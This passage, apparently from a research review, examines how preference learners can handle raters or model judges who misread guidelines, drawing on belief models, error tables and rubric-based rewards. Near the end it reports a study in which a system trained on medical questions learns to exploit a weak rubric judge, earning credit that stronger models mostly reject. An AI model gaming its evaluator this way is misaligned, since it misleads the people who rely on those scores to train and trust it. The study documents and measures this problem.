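These numbers are invented, and the result after reading the text depends heavily on them. If only 2% of raters misread such rules, the probability of a misreading at that stage is 28% instead of 68%. If authors accidentally write the opposite of what they mean only 1% of the time, it is 91%. A developer would need real estimates of both rates. The calculation also probably overstates the chance that the authors wanted long answers, because it assumes that 90% of raters would know this despite a text that says otherwise. Most raters would presumably do what the text says.

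It also leaves out raters who understand the rule and reject it. They would pick longer answers and still pass the question, so a pass wouldn't show that the authors wanted long answers.

### Are written guidelines enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. A later blog post, *Normative assumptions*, describes them as what distinguishes two planner–reward pairs that produce the same behaviour. Written guidelines seem an obvious source of these assumptions, since they state what their writers want.

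However, writing is also behaviour. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that a learner can treat any text as a "speech act", something a person produced for some reason, without believing what it says. We do this when we listen to a dishonest politician. In the calculation above, the text is useful only because authors who want short answers are much more likely to ask for them. If the learner thought both kinds of author equally likely to write "prefer the shorter", the odds would stay at 1 to 9. The odds change because the learner assumes that people usually write what they mean, and the guidelines give it something to apply that assumption to.

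Asking people to confirm what they meant raises the same difficulty. *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or partial truths, but points out that the labels are just more human statements. A rater may also misunderstand a comprehension question or guess the answer that will keep them employed.

Armstrong doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the learner then understands enough to use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled that a few examples don't generalise, and the learner makes large mistakes wherever nobody has provided labels. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because it would be very good at learning the wrong categories.

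The optimistic scenario seems much more likely for the length rule. Armstrong is worried about inferring everything a person values, but here the learner only has to decide which of two lengths the authors prefer, and they can tell it. Assuming that people usually mean what they write is fairly safe for the word "shorter". The assumption is less useful for a word like "helpful", because the authors may mean what they wrote without having decided what it implies for a particular pair of answers.

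### Learning people's biases from data

A developer might hope to avoid choosing assumptions by letting a neural network learn how people go wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around small mazes collecting rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. The researchers also included perfectly rational people, and versions of every type with random errors added.

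Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers knew the network would need help. In every version, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar mazes. In one version, they also told the network the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes, so that it could learn the person's biases there and use them to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In another, they gave it no rewards but trained it to imitate a perfectly rational planner before letting it adjust to the person's behaviour. They scored each version by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the rewards it had inferred.

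| What the learner assumed about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner everywhere, with most rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner everywhere, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Same planner everywhere, and nothing else | 2.6% |

Without known rewards or a rational starting point, the network learned practically nothing about what people wanted. Yet this version was the best at predicting what they would do. It predicted 72% of the moves of perfectly rational people in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. It had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour well, but the reward was meaningless by itself. Christiano had anticipated this in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), arguing that a more accurate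 model of behaviour doesn't tell us which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. He called the model of people's errors "the main affair" for a system meant to do better than the people it learns from.

The two successful versions would treat a misread guideline very differently. Starting from a rational planner means assuming that people mostly do what they are trying to do. If a rater consistently picks longer answers, and we treat the intention of the guideline's authors as the goal, the learner will probably conclude that the authors wanted long answers. It would need other evidence to conclude instead that the rater had read the guideline as the opposite of what it meant.

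Known rewards are more useful because they let the learner detect directly that the rater gets the length rule wrong. The equivalent for raters is a set of gold items. The learner still has to assume that the rater reads the rule the same way on other items. Shah and colleagues also supplied the correct labels for seven-eighths of their data, which developers couldn't afford to do. But a single reversed rule is much simpler than the biases in the mazes, so a few gold items might be enough.

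The experiment offers some hope that a system can learn people's biases once its developer has made some reasonable assumptions, but it used only simulated people, none of whom had misunderstood an instruction. The neural network was also a poor substitute for an exact planning algorithm. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, a learner with an exact model of them obtained 98% of the reward, while the two successful networks obtained about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he had come to mostly agree that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable model, although it probably leads to wrong conclusions when people make systematic mistakes. He also doubted that his method would matter much for aligning very advanced AI.

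### Are ordinary assumptions about people good enough?

People infer each other's goals all the time without known rewards or long calculations. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a blog post, suggests that we may have built-in expectations about how behaviour relates to preferences, and that developers could give similar expectations to AI systems. In the comments, one reader imagines two business owners. One is trying to make a profit, and the other is trying to make a loss but always does the opposite of what they intend. The reader doubts that anyone could tell them apart. The post's author replies that he would refuse to believe the second description, because he has a strong prior that people pursue things they want.

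This is a good reply, and it probably works for most everyday purposes. Christiano also accepts that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving, though he doubts they would be for designing a city or running a company. Rating answers for length is a narrow task. But the assumption that people are competently pursuing what they want also leads a learner to take a misreader's labels at face value. For raters, the learner needs to assume more specifically that they are trying to follow the guidelines, that they usually understand them, and that when a rater's labels clearly contradict the guidelines, the rater is more likely to have misread them than the guidelines are to contain a misprint.

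A weaker assumption might be that people eventually learn to make the right choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose average shortfall from the best possible choices disappears with practice. An observer who assumes only this can work out which option the person prefers in each situation, but generally not by how much. That would be enough to recover the direction of the length rule. But a rater can get better at following the intended rule only if someone tells them when they are wrong. Without feedback, they will get better at following their own reading of it.

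Shared assumptions are less reliable when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of a shopper who offers more for a product after hearing an irrelevant large number. Nearly everyone would call this a bias. If the shopper offers more because the seller complimented them, people may be less sure, and if the exchange is being broadcast, paying more may be sensible. The shopper does the same thing each time, but whether we call it a mistake depends on what we think people care about. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

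A rater's misreading can be hard to distinguish from deliberate disagreement. Two raters may both pick the long answer about boiling water, one because they misread the length rule and the other because they disagree with it on principle. If the first rater has reread the rule since giving the label, both may repeat it correctly when asked, and then neither their labels nor the comprehension question will separate them. The developer would have to ask each rater why they chose the longer answer, and believe what they said.

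## How can a learner model what the rater believes?

A learner can't tell from labels alone whether a rater is confused, but it can infer more if its developer assumes something about how beliefs lead to choices. A belief model is an explicit account of what the rater thinks is true, or thinks the job is. The learner uses it to infer what someone with those beliefs must want, given their choices. Most existing belief models describe people who are wrong about the world or about a machine rather than about their instructions, but some of the methods can be adapted to a misread guideline.

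### A closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person looking for somewhere to eat in a small town. The person takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a donut store. If the person knows the town well, they may have taken the long route to avoid being tempted by the donuts. But that route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The person may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

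The learner considers these explanations together. It describes each possible person by how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they act. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person).

To calculate P(route | person), the learner has the imaginary person plan with their own beliefs instead of the facts. This links the learner's conclusions about beliefs to its conclusions about preferences. The route suggests that the person likes noodles if they were confident that the noodle shop was open, but it gives no evidence either way if they knew the shop was closed. The learner assigns a probability to each possibility.

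The pedestrian is imaginary, so the researchers had no real preferences to check and compared the learner with human judges instead. They asked 40 people to explain the detour in their own words. The people and the learner agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both ranked a false belief about the noodle shop above resistance to temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once. The learner gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but the margin of error on the human figure was seven percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

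Human judgment is also a doubtful standard when a rater has misread the guidelines. Someone who hadn't seen the guidelines and watched a rater pick long answers all day would probably conclude that the rater liked long answers. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### Beliefs about how things work

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. A driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for a dry road. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) keep the Boltzmann model but calculate each action's value from the consequences the person expects, not the real ones.

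If a person's goal and beliefs are both unknown, the learner can explain any action by assuming the person expected it to lead straight to whatever they wanted. Reddy and colleagues therefore first have people carry out several tasks whose goals the researchers know, and the learner finds the beliefs that best explain their actions. It then holds those beliefs fixed while inferring the person's intentions in new tasks. In simulations, this worked much better than estimating goals and beliefs at the same time.

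The researchers tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant worked out where each command would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game and steered it there in the real one. Players crashed less often, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

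The fitted model was useful, but it may not describe what the players believed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time might fly in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model because an accurate one is too demanding. The difference would matter for raters, since explaining a rule can help someone who has misunderstood it but not someone who is too rushed to apply it.

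Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, apply the idea to people who rate a robot's behaviour. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for doing the right thing. In their model, the owner imagines the best behaviour the robot could manage, given the owner's beliefs about it, and rates the robot by how closely its actual behaviour matches. The learner estimates the owner's preferences and beliefs together.

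The researchers tested this with an imaginary robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Some participants rated a humanoid robot and others a less human-looking one, with 12 usable responses for each. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but its raters expected more spills than the other group did. The humanoid's raters also cared more about their robot getting wet (3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.83). The learner that modelled beliefs recovered this difference in preferences from the ratings. A version that assumed everyone understood the robots inferred the opposite. The groups were small, but the result illustrates well how a false belief can reverse what a learner infers.

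Gong and Zhang get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any goal can explain any behaviour by fixing in advance how preferences and beliefs combine to produce a rating. They admit that several combinations can still fit the same ratings. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem: a learner can't distinguish an expert who expects a high reward from one who is too optimistic about what will happen. They partly address it by adding an adjustable assumption that experts understand their environment accurately. An equivalent assumption about raters would have the same drawback as Shah and colleagues' rational starting point, because it would make a misreading look like what the guideline writers wanted.

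All these methods assume that beliefs affect feedback, and there is now experimental evidence that they do. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people to help an elf reach a cookie without falling into holes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the others that it was slippery. Participants never saw the elf try a route, so they couldn't find out whether they were right. Those told the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes, whether they were comparing routes, correcting them or blocking them with obstacles. Switching to another type of feedback therefore probably wouldn't solve the problem.

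The researchers also asked participants how likely the elf was to slip near a hole. Changes in this belief accounted for a shift in feedback of about 0.59 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.33 on icy ones. But the instructions also had an effect of 0.48 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.66 on icy ones that the answers didn't explain. Perhaps one question captured only part of what participants believed, or perhaps some participants did what they thought the researchers wanted.

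### What the rater thinks happened

A rater can understand how a robot works and still be wrong about what it did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and people approved. Ordinary training would reward the hand for moving to that position. A learner with an accurate model of what people believed could attribute their approval to grasping instead.

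Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let λ(*ω*) be how strongly feature *ω* is really present and *R*(*ω*) how much the rater values it. Their feature belief function, ε, gives how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present, based on what they saw. Then

true score = Σ λ(*ω*) *R*(*ω*), and rater's score = Σ ε(*ω*) *R*(*ω*), where both sums run over all the features.

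Suppose grasping is the only feature that matters, and a rater gives the misleading video 5 points. The rater believes the hand grasped the ball, so ε = 1 and the learner infers that grasping is worth 5. In fact λ = 0, so the video's true score is 0.

Even a learner that knows ε exactly may not be able to work out every value. In another of their examples, a person scores computer programs, one of which contains a security flaw that the person doesn't notice. If the person never believes they are looking at a flaw, the learner can't tell from their scores how much they dislike flaws. It could even conclude that flaws are good without contradicting any score.

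The remedy is to add a program with a flaw that the person does notice. Suppose they give it −3 points and give 2 points to the program with the hidden flaw, and the two programs look otherwise identical to them. The learner can infer that the person deducts 5 points for a flaw they notice. It can then correct the score of the program with the hidden flaw to −3, even though the person is still wrong about that program.

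In general, ambiguity remains when the learner could change the feature values *R* in a way that alters some true score but none of the rater's scores. Lang and Forré write the ambiguity as Λ(ker *E* ∩ *V*), where *E* turns feature values into the rater's scores, Λ turns them into true scores, and *V* contains the values the learner considers possible. The kernel, ker *E*, contains the changes that don't affect the rater's scores. The ambiguity vanishes if those changes, within *V*, don't affect the true scores either. One way to guarantee this is to show the rater enough examples that the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the rater believes they have seen.

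For a learner, getting a belief model is harder than using one. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model always exists, with "goodness" as its only feature, but anyone who knew that model would already know the answer. They also prove that the learner can use a more flexible model in place of the exact one, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. Their main results also assume that people give exact numerical scores.

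Their method suits a rater who doesn't recognise 212 °F as the boiling point of water. It could treat the label as coming from someone who prefers correct answers but believed the short one was wrong. A rater who has the length rule backwards is different, because they may be right about every feature of both answers. We could add "follows the length rule" as a feature and say that this rater believes the longer answer has it. The equations would still work, but they would require knowing in advance who had misread the rule.

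### What the rater expects the system to do

Raters may also think about what a system will do with their advice. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a skilled driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's choice may depend on how good they expect the car to become. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, express this as

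P(path 1 preferred) = σ( β [ Σ γ^t *A*(*s*_t, *a*_t) on path 1 − Σ γ^t *A*(*s*_t, *a*_t) on path 2 ] ).

The advantage *A*(*s*, *a*) is how much better action *a* is in situation *s* than what the rater expects the system to do there, assuming the system then behaves as the rater expects. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. This is still a Boltzmann model, but the rater's expectations now determine what counts as a good choice.

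The researchers also give a limit on how much a wrong expectation can cost. If *J* is the average total reward that the trained system earns, and the rater's estimate of the value of one action is wrong by δ, then

*J*(after mistaken labels) ≥ *J*(after ideal labels) − δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an error of δ = 1 point lowers the discounted return by at most 10 points. The wrong action loses at most δ each time the system reaches the situation where it errs, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that labels are noise-free, that each comparison covers a single step, and that the system learns a separate action for every situation and follows every label, conditions that language models don't meet.

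The paper's definition of δ also has a problem, because it counts any belief that leads to the best labels as ideal and measures δ from the nearest one. Suppose a risky option earns 1 point if the system handles it well and loses 1 if it doesn't, while a safe option earns nothing. The trained system would always handle the risk well, but a rater expects it to fail 51% of the time and so picks the safe option. A rater who expected failure 49% of the time would have given the ideal label. The two raters value the risky option at −0.02 and 0.02, so δ is at most 0.04 and the formula limits the loss to 0.4. But if the points arrive one step later, the real loss is 0.9. The limit holds if δ is the rater's error about what the option is worth to the best trained system.

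In a simulated grid with cliffs, raters with accurate expectations usually produced the best system, but not always. When the system moved at random 10% of the time, it earned an average of 3.11 points with labels from a rater who expected perfect control and 1.47 with labels from a rater who knew about the randomness.

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether expectations affect real people's labels. They had 259 people compare videos of a simulated car driving quickly or cautiously. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. After attention checks and balancing, 46 remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these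 two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for caution 31 percentage points more often than the one who had seen good driving. The control group didn't differ significantly from either.

This suggests that a short video can influence labels, but it doesn't test the formula. The crash may have made people more anxious about accidents in general, rather than less confident in this car. The researchers also analysed only the answers people gave with extreme confidence, which could have changed the result if the videos affected confidence too.

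### Error tables

These methods model beliefs about which shops are open, how a spacecraft or robot works, what a video shows and how well a car will drive, but none models what the rater thinks the guidelines ask for. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) likewise explains badly chosen objectives by the user's beliefs about the AI agent. Older research on unreliable observers offers a better starting point for modeling misreading.

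Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the correct entries. Their method gives each observer a table of how likely they are to report each answer for each possible correct answer. To apply this to raters, the learner can first treat the majority vote on each item as provisionally correct. It uses these votes to estimate each rater's table, then uses the tables to recalculate which answers are probably correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

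*STABLEVAL* (2026) still uses such a table for each rater when evaluating AI systems, to account for people who are consistently strict or lenient.

An error table lets the learner use labels from a rater who is usually wrong, such as one who has the length rule backwards, by reversing them. But the method usually gives each rater one table for the whole job. For example, both answers might be correct in half the pairs and only one in the rest. If the misreader picks the intended answer 20% of the time when both are correct and 80% of the time when only one is, the average is 50%. The learner then can't distinguish a careful rater with one wrong idea from someone who flips a coin, so it ignores all of the rater's labels.

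Misreadings cause more trouble when several raters share them. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), which also estimates true labels from fallible ones, assumes that people make mistakes independently. It notes that raters may use their own reasoning when the guidelines lack specific instructions. If many of them reason the same way, their errors won't be independent and their agreement will look like accuracy. Xu and Jurgens write that methods descended from Dawid and Skene treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items.

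### A hidden reading for each rater

A model of misreading can keep the idea of estimating something hidden about each rater, but replace the general error table with a particular reading of the guidelines. For the length rule, let *z* be either "prefer the shorter" or "prefer the fuller". Each rater adopts one reading and applies it to every pair, with occasional slips. The probability of all the labels from one rater is then

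P(labels) = Σ P(*z*) × Π P(label | *z*), where the sum runs over the possible readings and the product over the rater's labels.

A rater's early choice changes the learner's predictions of later ones, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's model of habits. When only one answer in a pair is correct, both readings of the guidelines predict the same choice, so on those pairs the learner can keep trusting a rater who misreads the guidelines.

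Suppose the learner knows that the authors wanted shorter answers, and thinks that any given rater has a 30% chance of having the rule backwards. Raters still slip 20% of the time. After ten pairs in which both answers are correct, it would reach these conclusions:

| Times the rater picked the fuller answer | Probability that the rater misread the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.01% |
| 4 of 10 | 2.6% |
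| 5 of 10 | 30% |
| 6 of 10 | 87% |
| 8 of 10 | 99.94% |

If a rater picks the fuller answer eight times out of ten, six more choices fit the misreading than don't. Each of those six multiplies the odds that the rater misread the guidelines by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 3:7 to about 1,755:1. The learner can then reverse this rater's preference about length and leave their other judgements unchanged.

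The model also improves the pooled estimate. In the earlier example, where 30% of raters had the rule backwards, the Boltzmann learner estimated the shorter answer's advantage at 0.49 instead of 1.39. With enough labels from each rater, a hidden-reading model would find two groups, one choosing shorter answers about 80% of the time and the other about 20%. It would recover the 1.39 for the group that understood the rule.

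But the learner can identify which group understood the guidelines only because we specified what the authors wanted. If it had initially assigned equal probability to the authors wanting short or long answers, the same eight choices out of ten would have left the probability of misreading at its initial 30%.

The model also depends on its list of possible readings. If a rater thinks "shorter" means fewer sentences, but the list contains only "prefer the shorter" and "prefer the fuller", the learner will assign that rater one of those two readings or attribute the difference to slips. A developer could build a better list from the questions raters ask during a pilot, or perhaps have a language model suggest likely misunderstandings. A rater's reading can also change during the job, so the model should allow *z* to change occasionally.

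Research on reward learning doesn't seem to have produced a tested method for this, although some recent work comes close. Chew and colleagues give each annotator a personal "latent truth", the answer that the annotator believes is correct for an item. They split it into an interpretation shared by the annotator population and the individual's stable deviation from it. The shared interpretation is the wrong baseline for measuring misreadings because it comes from the annotators, not from the people who wrote the guidelines. If most raters understood the length rule backwards, "prefer the fuller" would be the shared interpretation, and the model would treat the few who understood the rule correctly as the ones who deviated.

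## Is it better to correct the rater or bypass the labels?

A belief model corrects labels after raters have given them. Developers can also act earlier, by teaching raters to judge as intended or by having a language model apply the written guidelines instead. For something as simple as the length rule, the language model is probably the better choice now. But it can misread guidelines too, and when it does, nearly every label contains the same mistake.

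### Teaching raters

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of changing how people make comparisons. Their participants learned a game in which a van drives across a grid. The van loses a point for most moves and gains one for each coin. It gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, most of which stopped before the van had arrived.

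There are at least two sensible ways to compare unfinished routes. One is to count the points each route has earned so far, its partial return. The other is to ask how far the route falls short of the best possible play, its regret:

regret = *V*(start) − (points so far + *V*(end)),

where *V* is the most points the van could still earn from a given position. Suppose one route goes three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin, scoring −2, while the other goes three squares towards it and scores −3. The first route has the higher partial return, but it also has more regret, because it leaves the van six squares further from its destination than the second does.

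A learner that assumes people choose routes by counting points will misinterpret their choices if they are choosing by regret. Researchers usually respond by improving the learner's model of people, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model. They showed people each route's partial return or regret, taught them to calculate one of these and choose by it, or reworded the question. They then checked whether the intended model predicted these people's choices better than a control group's.

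| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use them | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them. But it requires knowing the reward in advance, so it only shows what is possible. Training is more practical. Participants practised on example pairs, and after each one the researchers explained which route was better and why. Labels from people trained on regret produced a better reward than the control group's labels did, but labels from people trained on partial return produced a worse one. The researchers attribute the worse result to a mathematical weakness of learning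 from partial return. Getting people to follow a model is therefore not enough if the model is a poor one to learn from.

The training also didn't always carry over to new material. When participants moved to a spaceship game with different scoring, those trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret fitted the regret model no better than the control group did. The researchers suspect fatigue. On seven-point scales, the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at working out the answer (4.6 against 6.0). The control group also chose largely by regret without training, which left less room for improvement. A rater who learned the length rule on trivia questions could probably apply it to programming questions, but might struggle to do the same with a dozen interacting rules.

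Rewording had the weakest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, one new wording was meant to move people towards a different model but significantly moved them towards regret, so people can misread a reworded question too.

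These experiments mostly leave out the most confused people, because the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a quiz about the game or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. They excluded 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. Only one of the 11 people trained on regret failed these checks, compared with nine of 19 in each of the other two groups, so the training may have helped some people understand the game. But the main results are about people who already understood the task and learned to apply a particular rule.

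### Clarifying the question or shaping the answer?

One objection is that this just tells raters what to answer. In the training experiment, one group's final question was "which path has the highest score so far?", which requires arithmetic rather than a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to choose.

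That was easy to guarantee in a game where the researchers assigned the points. Raters who judge chatbot answers bring their own values, and training could stop their labels from expressing them. The data contain a hint of this. The researchers asked trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale where 7 meant always. The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. The partial-return group seems to have kept its own opinion of what made a route better while giving labels that followed the rule.

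This kind of training suits raters who are extending the designers' judgement, in Coyne's sense, but it would defeat the purpose if the labels were meant to show the raters' own preferences or decisions. Designers can at least word questions to make the rater's role clear. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" signals limited authority, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an output implies that the rater has a say. The first question might be enough to correct a rater who understands the length rule but thinks the company is paying for an honest opinion.

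### Giving the guidelines to a language model

The other approach is to have a language model read the guidelines and judge the answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed a model two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They trained a reward model on the language model's choices about harmlessness, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They accurately describe this as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles", since the reward model learns whatever the judge took the principles to mean.

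Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI thought that general principles of this kind left the judge too much discretion. They had also struggled to convey their own guidelines to human raters. When ranking responses to messages about self-harm, some raters favoured answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they therefore split their policy into narrow statements, such as "Response contains a short apology." A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward. The resulting system scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

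The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model was used. The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to tune the judge's prompts, and accuracy on these ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

Developers now often use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace how rubrics spread from evaluating models to training them. In the method of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own rubric with weighted criteria. If all the criteria describe good qualities, the reward is

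*R* = Σ *w*ₖ *g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For the boiling-water question, a rubric might give correctness a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1. The long answer should then score 0.75, but a judge that misread the brevity criterion would give it 1.

### How often do model judges misread a rubric?

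Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 outputs, each paired with one criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and on criteria it didn't, so guessing scores 50. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the best judge of coding work, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Human annotators scored about the same, at 94.5 and 90.5. Stronger models released since then may do better.

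The judges made two main kinds of error. Some accepted partial evidence as enough, while others added requirements that weren't in the rubric. In one example, an assistant correctly refused to reveal a password but mentioned the confidential rule that forbade it. The criterion prohibited exposing hidden instructions, but the judge passed the answer because the assistant had kept the password secret.

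Many of these errors are probably closer to misreadings than to slips. *Rubricon* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote among repeated judgements by the same model helped, but most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Further votes can't correct an error the model makes every time.

Judges do much worse on disputed criteria. In Pan, Lin and colleagues' *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o scored 84% on the easier items and 56% on the harder ones. Other language models set the reference labels, and people who checked a sample agreed with only 85% of them, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark.

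Training can make a judge's errors more common, because the system learns to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a system on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then checked the judge's verdicts against those of three stronger models. At first, all three rejected 39% of the criteria the system had newly earned credit for. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit to an answer that did half of what a criterion required, in nearly the same proportions.

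The choice of judge can also affect the length of answers, even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with different judges. Before training, 4% of its answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, 16% did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 97% did with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges may not have misread anything, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters without lowering its score.

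### One misreading in every label

Suppose that any reader, human or model, has a 10% chance of getting the length rule backwards. With 21 human raters who err independently, the chance that most of them get it backwards is less than one in 700,000. With a single model judge, the chance that most labels are backwards is 10%. The expected share of bad labels is the same either way, but the human errors will usually only weaken the preference for shorter answers, while the judge's error would reverse it.

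The 10% figure is far too high for a current model reading "prefer the shorter", though perhaps not for a subtler rule. Human misreadings also aren't always independent, as with the workers asked for "fake dogs". Still, a reversed rule does a lot of damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, reports that negating the rubrics reduced scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm.

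The hidden-reading model also can't detect misreadings if a single judge labels everything, because it works by comparing raters. But a judge's misreading is easier to fix once someone finds it, since the developer can change the prompt and relabel the whole dataset without retraining a workforce.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16% on research reports. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, this is well above the roughly 4% expected from independent errors at those accuracies.

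Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a stronger connection when they compared language models with classifiers that return probabilities without writing out any reasoning. When one classifier, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On graded criteria, the judges also agreed with one another more than with human labels. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, though the researchers didn't test this. If so, adding more judges won't help, because they will all lack the same unwritten conventions.

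Disagreement between judges can still be useful. When Liu and colleagues averaged two judges' scores, the trained model did worse than with the better judge alone (0.307 against 0.338 on a medical benchmark). When they also excluded answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, the model did slightly better than with either judge alone (0.347).

No judge can read an instruction that is missing from the guidelines. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to choose one interpretation of a term like "legitimate viewpoints", even where people reasonably differ. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that better reasoning can't resolve a trade-off that the rubric omits. A judge asked to compare the two paracetamol answers would still pick one. The paper tests a rule that requires the judge to defer in such cases, which seems a sensible default.

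### What each approach can fix

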